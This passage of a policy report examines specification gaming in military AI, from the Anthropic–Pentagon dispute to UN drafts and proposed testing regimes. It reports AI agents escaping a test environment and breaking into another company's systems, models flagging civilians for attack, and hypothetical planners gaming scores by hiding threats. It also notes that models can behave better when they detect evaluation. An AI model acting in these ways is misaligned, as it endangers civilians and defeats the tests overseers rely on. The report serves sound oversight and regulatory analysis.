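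Both sources describe weapons in service or in development for the Pentagon, so a company could demonstrate a language model directing an armed drone on a test range without contradicting either. This would show that direct control is possible, but its value as evidence of gaming would depend on what instruction the model received and what else it could have done.

Some commentators write as if foundation models already control weapons directly. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) describes AI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. He then asks readers to imagine similar agents with weapons and says this is already happening, citing the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. But the code that investigators reported finding points to a trained detector, and the drone's Nvidia computer does not show that a language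 model was on board.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The use of language models in weapons became the subject of a legal fight in 2026. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* explains that Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

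In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about language models, but that the dispute was unnecessary because the military use in question was still hypothetical. He also criticised the company for using the vague phrase "fully autonomous weapons".

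The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority considered it reasonable, given the company's refusal to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

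Anthropic then asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of former officials supported a rehearing, warning that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

The Pentagon had meanwhile prepared to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also describes the first deployments of advanced models adapted for military use. Changing suppliers would not by itself remove the risk of specification gaming, since models from every company included in the tests on office work and coding showed it.

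The appeals court's main practical concern was that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Gaming is close to the opposite problem, because the model continues when it should stop and report that it cannot do the task. Allowing the model to give up was one of the few remedies that worked in the data entry test. A military customer that treats every refusal or early stop as a defect could therefore end up with a model that always produces a plan, even when it can meet the stated goal only by gaming it.

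## Which present systems are exposed, and to what

Five questions turn the three-part test for gaming into a way of grading real weapons:

1. *Is there a score?* It has to rank possible behaviours, which a simple threshold does not do.
2. *What searches for higher scores?* The answer may be a training algorithm, a solver, a language model, a team of engineers adjusting settings, or nothing.
3. *Does it search before or during use?* Only a search during use can find new exploits after the weapon is fielded.
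4. *Which actions can it choose among?* Assigning interceptors leaves less room for exploits than writing the list of threats.
5. *Can those actions affect the score by unintended means?* A policy that controls a radar may be able to make missiles vanish from the screen without stopping them.

Whether a system is exposed can depend on details that the public seldom sees. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where a rocket will land and assesses whether the rocket is worth intercepting, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. If the software only checks the predicted point against a map of defended places, it has no score, but if it weighs the expected damage from every rocket against the interceptors left, it has a score and also searches during use.

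### What SIPRI counted in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey for SIPRI is the best baseline for how common fixed logic used to be. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 military systems, 175 of them armed. At least 154 of the 381 had some autonomy in targeting, including 24 surveillance systems with no known weapons. Of the other 130, 50 only advised a human operator and 49 could attack without human involvement. The remaining 31 were mostly air defences, and it was unclear from public sources whether they could fire on their own.

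The recognition software in these systems compared a signal with a stored template, and the two either matched or did not. It typically recognised tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. If several targets matched, the system prioritised them by preset criteria. No system could learn a new type of target after deployment. On this evidence, nearly all of the 49 systems ran on fixed logic.

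"Fixed" is a safer word here than "hand-written". The survey also says that developers need large data samples to train and test target recognition algorithms, so they probably used a modest search to arrive at some of the templates at design time.

The survey counts designs, so Phalanx is one entry however many ships carry it. It leaves out guided munitions but includes weapons that nobody had fielded. For example, it lists 17 active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, but only seven of them were in use. It found only four loitering weapons in service that could complete an attack on their own, all of them Israeli.

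Newer descriptions of the older air defences add little. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls Patriot and Aegis deterministic, but only by quoting Breaking Defense, so it is not independent evidence about the current software.

### One label for 26 systems

A newer list appears in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues. They propose the label "AI-LAWS" (AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems) for any system that meets two criteria. Machine learning must be necessary to the system's function and bring risks such as misidentified targets. The system must also contribute to the use of lethal force, even if it only advises a person.

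The paper lists 26 examples and marks 14 as deployed, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. The examples include Lavender, Israeli software that ranks people as possible targets; Defense Llama, a language model for military staff; Orca, a robotic submarine; and Geran-2, a Russian long-range attack drone.

These systems have little in common when judged by the five questions. Lavender ranks people but cannot attack them. A language model that plans operations could search for unintended ways to satisfy an order. The basic Geran-2 flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. This requires no machine learning, so the Geran-2 seems to fail the paper's first criterion. It may be on the list because the caption covers systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", and an unmanned weapon can be quite simple.

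The list also marks the Turkish Kargu drone as deployed. A UN report suggested that Kargus may have autonomously hunted fighters in Libya in 2020. Borsari of CEPA writes that the UN panel could not support the claim, and that the manufacturer says an operator must order each attack. Kargu can still qualify as an AI-LAWS, because the second criterion allows for a human in control.

The label suits the paper's purpose of regulating risks that many learned systems share, such as failure in unfamiliar conditions. But it is a poor guide to specification gaming, because the list omits what the machine learning in each system does, what score developers trained it on, and whether it still searches during use.

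Other recent inventories do not fill this gap. Wood and colleagues sort military AI by the job it does, which is much more useful, but they do not count systems. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems, but these are processors, memory units and sensors, and a processor that can run a neural network may not be running one.

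### When a maker says only "AI"

"AI" can help a drone with at least four jobs: navigating, tracking a target, recognising one, and choosing which to attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) carries a Ukrainian ministry's account of several of these, including navigation software that compares the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. A mistake in navigation sends the drone to the wrong place, but the navigation software doesn't decide what counts as a target.

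Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls AI "fairly standard issue" on small attack drones, mostly meaning lock-on, which it compares to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a more advanced module for about $70 that recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadow, where simpler software would lose the pattern of pixels. Its founder says the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade, though this is a seller's preliminary figure. The pilot still chooses the target with this module.

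Percentages of automation are even less informative. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, a Ukrainian interceptor drone automated 95 percent of its engagement with a Shahed and left the operator one click. The advertised figure could be the same whether that click selected the Shahed, which would make the interceptor semi-autonomous, or only started the mission and left the interceptor to choose its own target.

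The amount of training data is not strong evidence of how exposed a system is either. The maker of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises deep learning on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would be between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at common frame rates. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the number of different scenes could be small. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kyiv Independent that marketing probably drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

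The most important unclear case is Hornet, an attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. According to a Janes reference work, the drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

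Other accounts give people a larger role. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, the operator sees which types of target the software has detected and decides which to attack. United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, citing the German newspaper BILD, adds that the software prioritises targets before an operator approves them.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, argues in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) that the Ukrainian Hornet drone has no "smart AI". He says it simply flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and switches on software that looks for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin has reason to belittle a Ukrainian weapon, and his description doesn't rule out learning, because software that recognises trucks through a camera very probably contains a trained classifier.

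All of these accounts could be true if Hornet has several modes, or if it needs an operator's approval while it has a radio link and attacks on its own after losing the link. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* is right that the AI's precise role is very hard to establish.

This uncertainty matters greatly for who decides to kill, but less for specification gaming. Each account is consistent with a trained recogniser inside a fixed sequence of steps, and none describes software that compares plans in flight. Training could have left a shortcut in the recogniser, but Hornet would not search for new ones.

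A Swedish drone is a clearer example of the same general design. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone chose and bombed a target, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. A decoy inside the permitted area might fool the drone's recogniser, but a limit on the area does not depend on recognition.

The third question is also hard to answer for Russia's newest drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on December 2, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not show that the drones over Kyiv did so. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska say recent daytime attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If so, each drone's software may not change during flight while its developers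 keep optimising the next version, and exposure to specification gaming depends on the score they use.

### Swarms, combat aircraft and target lists

Public descriptions of swarms usually cover what the drones do together, but not how the software decides it. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes software from the company Swarmer. A person sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Euromaidan Press reports that the software has been used in more than a hundred missions.

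A simple rule, such as sending the drone with the least battery first, would fit this description, as would a solver or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The software has few choices, which leaves little to exploit, but control over timing can be enough to game a score. If the score subtracted points for every drone lost and gave too few for a hit, the highest-scoring plan would be to wait until the batteries ran down.

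Combat aircraft are the clearest case of exposure through training. Wood and colleagues report that the German company Helsing tested its Centaur software in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur had full control of flight and air combat against another piloted Gripen, while a human on board supervised. Helsing says the software relies on reinforcement learning and can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The word "virtual" suggests the learning happens in a simulator before flight.

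A policy of this kind is produced by searching for a high score before use, and it can choose from many manoeuvres, some of which could affect its sensors or its opponent in unintended ways. That makes gaming possible, but no public evidence shows that Centaur has done it. Uncrewed aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 and Turkey's Kizilelma were still in development when Wood and colleagues wrote in February 2026, and no public source establishes that either uses a similar policy. Small Wars Journal says that the comparable American programme leaves the final decision to use force to a person. The policy would then be unable to make that decision, but it would still choose the manoeuvres leading up to it.

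SIPRI distinguishes software that recommends targets, a form of decision support, from autonomous weapons. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender, a system of this kind, gives each person a risk score based on signs such as phone use, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of the public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

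A score that rises when people change address often risks being misspecified, because people also move often when a war destroys their homes. Attacks could therefore unintentionally raise the scores of the people they displace. But as described, Lavender only sorts a list and does not choose attacks to raise scores. Gaming would require something more, such as developers who repeatedly adjusted the software and kept whichever version produced the most approved targets.

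A tool for ranking artillery plans is closer to a planner. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* that one is in trials. Its exposure depends on whether it ranks three plans that officers wrote or generates thousands and keeps the best, which is much riskier.

Human review may catch fewer bad recommendations as the number of attacks grows. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* cites a White House figure of 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of a war, or about 340 a day. The figure does not show how many of those targets came from software recommendations.

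Language models can also choose unlawful targets without gaming anything. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports tests by the American company Vals AI in which leading AI systems flagged civilians, medics and ambulances for attack. In one comparison, Vals AI gave 14 systems the same AI-generated image with two prompts. The first described a realistic scene with wounded people and medical staff, and the second described the image as coming from a computer game. To test for gaming, Vals AI would also have to vary the measure of success and see whether the models chose different targets.

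### The grades

The table applies the five questions to one example from each class. "From training" means that a search before use could have left an exploit in the product.

| Class and example | Status in late 2026 | What produces its behaviour | Misspecification | Enemy deception | Gaming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and close-in guns: Phalanx | In service | Written tests of how an object moves | Yes | Yes, with decoys | None known | Good: Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the tests, though the code is secret |
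| Radar-seeking munitions: Harpy | In service | A preset area and range of radar signals | Yes | Yes, with false transmitters | None known | Good: CEPA describes the limits that people set |
| Area air defence with assignment software: Patriot | In service | Written rules and a priority queue, perhaps now a solver | Yes | Yes, with decoys | Only if a solver has a bad score | Fair: ARI calls it deterministic, but current software is secret |
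| Drones with trained target recognition: Hornet | In mass use in Ukraine | Probably a trained recogniser in a fixed sequence, often with an operator | Yes | Yes, with dummy vehicles | Possible from training, none known in flight | Contested: Rozouvan and Militarnyi differ on who chooses |
| Cooperating munitions and swarms: Swarmer's software | In use in small groups | An undisclosed method orders and times the attacks | Yes | Yes, at least with dummy targets | Unknown, with few actions to exploit | Poor: Euromaidan Press gives missions, not methods |
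| Uncrewed combat aircraft: Helsing's Centaur software | Tested in a crewed jet, no public evidence of service | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, by exploiting its habits | Possible from training | Fair on the method, none on gaming: Wood and colleagues |
| Targeting-support software: Lavender | Deployed by 2024, later status unclear | A ranking of people by risk score | Yes | Yes, by changing habits | Possible if developers tune it to a bad measure | Fair: interviews that Wood and colleagues cite |
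| Foundation-model planners: Defense Llama | Demonstrated by 2024, later status unclear | A language model following written instructions | Yes | Yes, with false reports | Possible from training and during use | Good from civilian tests of other models, none from operations: Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it only as a demonstration |

Every class is open to misspecification and deception, but the gaming column separates systems with fixed rules from those with learned behaviour. Its entries for swarms and air defence could change if the makers published how their software works.

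### Points for strikes

A score kept outside a weapon can also influence it. Ukraine gives its units "e-points", which they can exchange for drones and other equipment. United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* values a point at about $242 and reports that soldiers earn extra points for using a $448 drone with machine-vision guidance.

In this system, people search for ways to earn points. Crews choose targets and drones, and manufacturers compete for their business. The extra points reward the equipment as well as the result, so two crews that destroy identical trucks may earn different amounts. This is a reasonable way to subsidize a new technology, but it makes points a less reliable measure of what a strike achieved.

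Resilience Media reports nearly 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025 and says the scheme has changed to encourage strikes further behind the front. Verification makes it harder to invent a hit, but a crew could still prefer targets that are easy to film, and a manufacturer could still improve whatever earns its customers the most points. No public evidence shows that either has happened.

### Are most deployed autonomous weapons still rule-based?

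They probably are, counted by type. All 17 active protection systems in SIPRI's survey were designed to fire without human approval, so they were presumably among the 49 systems that could attack on their own. Ten of the 17 were not in use, so at most 39 of the 49 were in service in 2017.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 14 deployed systems, four of which are command software. Even if the other ten all choose and attack targets by themselves using learned software, fixed logic would still account for about 80 percent of the combined total. Learned weapons would reach half only if the newer list had missed 29 of them, or if many of the older systems had left service or now ran different software. Russia and Ukraine build so many kinds of drone that a large omission is possible, but public sources name only a few that might attack without approval.

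Counting units used in Ukraine gives a less certain answer. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, drones carry out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes. A pilot chooses the target for most of these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail a fibre-optic cable that links them to the pilot.

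Guidance software has nonetheless spread quickly. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported that one company had sold 15,000 copies of its automated targeting software, about 0.4 percent of the 4 million drones Ukraine said it could make in a year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on small drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. But a drone whose software only follows a target picked by a pilot is semi-autonomous and should not be counted on either side.

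Bumblebee, another Perennial Autonomy drone, also uses AI to identify targets and has a human operator choose among them, according to a source cited in Rozouvan's *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (2026). KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI in Ukraine as still mainly "human-in-the-loop".

The result therefore depends heavily on Hornet. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is only about 1 percent of the drones Ukraine could build in that time at the 2024 rate, but it could be a large share of the weapons that choose their own targets. If a tenth of those Hornets attacked without approval, that would be 1,000 autonomous attacks by learned systems in three months. Ukraine has far fewer than 1,000 air defence batteries, but each battery can fire many missiles over many years, while a Hornet makes one attack. A fair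 comparison would count attacks, and nobody has published how many interceptors Ukraine or Russia fired in automatic mode.

The sceptics' claim that most autonomous weapons used in Ukraine are rule-based may depend on whether mines count. The Pentagon's directive excludes them, and Borsari calls them automatic rather than autonomous. Mines probably outnumber all other weapons in Ukraine that can attack without an operator, so including them would make the claim true by a wide margin, but it is uncertain without them.

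## Whether weapons policy and testing separate fixed rules from learned behaviour

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon mostly do not depend on whether its behaviour was programmed or learned. American policy and the texts drafted at the United Nations classify a weapon by what it can do without human intervention, so the rule-based Harpy and a drone with learned targeting can fall into the same class. Policy could still require different tests for them, but so far it has hardly done so.

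### The Pentagon's directive and Britain's guidance

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The armed forces must retest it after changes, including those that result from machine learning. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September and could alter any of these requirements.

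Machine learning is therefore a reason to repeat a test, but not to run a different kind of test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists human judgement, resilience to adversarial attacks, and review after model updates among the directive's goals. None of the goals it lists concerns reward hacking. The paper objects that the directive does not define how large an update must be to require a new review, or how often developers must re-evaluate a model they keep retraining.

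A good tester might still find specification gaming under these rules, because a drone that circles instead of attacking is not working as anticipated. Testers must also look for inputs an opponent would choose, because of the requirement about adaptive enemies. But training is also a search, and it can find weaknesses in the developers' own reward before any enemy is involved.

Britain's 2024 guidance is for AI, so what it covers depends on what officials call AI. It might not cover an old air defence system or a new solver. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the guidance proposes certification, third-party audits, and bans on delegating certain decisions to autonomous agents. They consider it a stronger foundation than the directive, but it is not binding and leaves open how to validate models that adapt.

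### The definition at the UN

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible international instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

Paragraph 25 of the report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without its operator intervening. A United Nations transcript records the chair explaining this description shortly before the adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had declined to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. Phalanx therefore seems to qualify, because although its job is to stop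 missiles, it could also shoot down an aircraft with people in it.

Like Directive 3000.09, the chair also distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Harpy therefore seems to qualify too, and neither result depends on whether any behaviour was learned.

The report also changed how closely a component must be tied to a weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this because in a network of sensors, analysis software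 and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target can change from one engagement to the next.

The looser wording could help address specification gaming, because a planning agent that selects targets for fixed-rule munitions might then count as part of the weapon, much as CSIS wants for software that commands munitions. But the wording may also cover too much. Sari warns that states might have to conduct a legal review of any asset that could feed information to an autonomous weapon, and nobody could test every combination of such assets.

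### What the UN drafts require of testing

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft), states should test these weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also review significant changes to targeting functions and try to prevent bias, including in data sets. The draft does not mention reward hacking or optimisation. It mentions machine learning once, in a clause stating that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

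This clause is meant for weapons that keep learning in the field. It would not cover a policy that learned an exploit in a simulator before its engineers froze it, because such a policy can misbehave without changing any parameter. It would also not cover the air defence solver that left two missiles unengaged, because the solver broke no limit that anyone had set. The planning agent that dropped mobile radars from its target list is harder to classify. The agent changed a parameter if people had already approved the list, but arguably changed nothing if it wrote the list itself.

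The reference to realistic simulations also has a weakness, because a learned policy that exploits its training simulator will pass any test run in that simulator. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegate argued on September 2 that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

The draft report of July 2026 was more demanding. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also required traceability, explainability, and adequately predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

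A predictable system can still game its specification. The hypothetical agent that turned its radar away from every approaching missile was perfectly predictable, and its radar never recorded a missile getting through. Testers applying a reliability requirement would catch this agent only if they first decided what it should do reliably and then measured that.

It is also unclear how binding any such requirement would be. The December draft used "should" for its testing measures and presented them as additions to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, recommended deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations" in its statement *Box IV* (2026). Just before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require states to share source code or training data. On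 that reading, each state would check its own weapons for gaming, and other states would have to trust its findings.

At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text was cut back during the last night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports a softened agreement.

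Both accounts describe an argument about legal force, not about kinds of software. States have two more years in which they could add a test for gaming, but because the treaty works by consensus, any one of them could block the test.

### The case for a separate category

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments wrote their rules for conventional autonomous weapons, which typically follow fixed logic, and that these rules are poorly suited to models whose decisions are hard to interpret and whose performance can decline after deployment. They would apply stricter oversight to AI-LAWS, which they define as systems that need machine learning to function and that contribute to the use of force, even if only by giving advice. The risks that concern them include unpredictable escalation, drift after deployment and poor performance in unfamiliar environments.

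Harpy does not meet the first criterion, and the paper treats it as a predictable older weapon that earlier rules already cover. A drone with a trained detector would probably meet both criteria, and so would a language model that recommends targets. The second criterion is useful because it applies to planning software that does not fire weapons.

For systems that qualify, the paper proposes shared tests of behaviour, minimum performance when conditions change, and records of how systems have failed. A voluntary group of states would write and keep revising the standards, while each government would test its own weapons and keep the sensitive details secret. The group would not need the consent of every party to the CCW, but it would have little influence over states that did not join.

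ARI wants the US Congress to act before the Pentagon buys a system. To win a contract, the maker of an AI system would have to demonstrate privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to supply a model card, a standard document that lists:

- the training data and their known gaps;
- the conditions in which the maker has validated the system, and those in which its performance should decline;
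- failures found in testing;
- uses for which the system is suitable, and uses for which it is not.

This would help a lot with a detector trained only on images of tanks in deserts, but less with gaming, because the card does not have to state what score the developers maximised. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no fixed data set, and a tester would want to see its reward formula first. The card would need only a small change to include the training reward, the solver's objective and any measure used to choose between versions.

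ARI also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot wait that long would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little from more than about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of automated driving, which is only a rough guide to how a missile crew would perform.

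The exemption is hard to avoid because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1,500 metres in five seconds, about 40 percent of the distance at which Phalanx opens fire. But the exemption would also cover many of the fixed-rule systems that have killed friendly forces.

The crew that shot down the Tornado also had a bigger problem than lack of time, because its information pointed to a missile. ARI puts the operator's decision time at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. On either account, a five-second pause would have changed nothing. A short pause is even less useful against a gamed plan, because the plan looks successful to the person approving it.

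### The case against

Defenders of the present system see learned weapons as an extension of older automation, and they think existing directives that require testing, operator training and robust design are enough. They argue that a learned weapon that can't be shown to work should fail the same review as a faulty written rule. This argument is right about the purpose of a review, because killing a family after misidentifying an aircraft or vehicle is just as harmful when the software is simple.

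A category based on machine learning would also fit this debate poorly. It would presumably exclude Patriot's classification rules, although they contributed to the Tornado crew's deaths. It would also exclude the solver that earned its best score by engaging one easy drone, because the solver gamed its objective without learning anything. The category would include many detectors that can fail badly but do not search for anything in flight. Makers might also describe a product as ordinary software to avoid the extra scrutiny.

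Simmons-Edler and colleagues could fairly reply that their criteria are meant to cover the particular risks of learned systems, and that gaming is not one of the examples they give. Their criticism of general rules is also strong, because a duty to test a weapon is of little use if nobody has specified what the tests must include.

The best policy is probably to keep a broad definition of autonomous weapons and let the testing depend on what produced the behaviour. Reviewers could ask whether anything in the weapon, its command software or its development selects behaviour by a score and, if so, require a search for gaming as well as the ordinary tests. This would cover solvers, learned policies and thresholds that engineers tuned to a trial. Patriot's fixed rules would still need the ordinary tests, which should have caught the Tornado problem.

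### What tests can show

Testers can check a fixed rule one condition at a time. For example, they can present Phalanx with objects moving just below, at and just above its speed limits, and confirm that it accepts and rejects the right ones. A rule that combines ten yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and a computer can test them all almost instantly.

Such a check shows what the rule does with each combination of conditions, but not which objects will meet them. For Patriot, one result might be that an object is classified as a missile if it descends like an anti-radiation missile and does not answer the IFF challenge. The software would pass, because that is the rule the engineers wrote. To find the danger, somebody has to ask which friendly aircraft could meet those conditions. The check would also miss the clock error at Dhahran and the confusion over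 Patriot's launchers, because neither lay in the rule's conditions.

A solver also needs to be tested against a measure of success that its objective leaves out. For an air defence solver, this might be the expected harm to the town. Testers would generate many different attacks and compare the solver's choice with a simple alternative, such as engaging the closest threat first. They would look for attacks where the solver's choice scores better on its own objective but leads to more expected harm to the town than the alternative.

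The solver that maximised the share of engaged targets it destroyed would quickly fail testing, because engaging only the drone raised its score but stopped fewer threats than firing at all three. One such case is enough to show that the objective is faulty. If an attack is small, testers can check every possible assignment, so they can also establish that it contains no such case.

Testers usually can't examine every possibility with a learned policy, and random trials can miss rare failures. If 3,000 independent simulated engagements produce no failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such engagements is below 0.1 percent. But if an exploit appears in one engagement out of 10,000, the chance that all 3,000 trials miss it is 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 74 percent. A failure rate that low might be acceptable if the conditions for the exploit arose by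 chance, but an enemy who discovered them could create them every time.

Testers therefore need their own optimiser, which would vary the weather, the targets and the enemy's tactics to find engagements in which the policy earns a high reward but does badly by the separate measure. If the search finds none, that is evidence but not proof that the policy has no such failures, and the evidence is stronger the more extensive the search.

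The separate measure stays useful only while nobody optimises for it. If developers repeatedly adjust the weapon after seeing the results, the measure gradually becomes another score to game. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a related problem, in which repeated tuning for one setting worsens performance in others. A weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate parts of Europe might do badly in the tropics. Test teams should therefore keep some scenarios hidden from the developers.

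Testers still need to show detectors images unlike their training data, and to give planning agents the same order with a different measure of success. They must keep that order from looking like an exercise, because a model that detects an evaluation may behave better during it.
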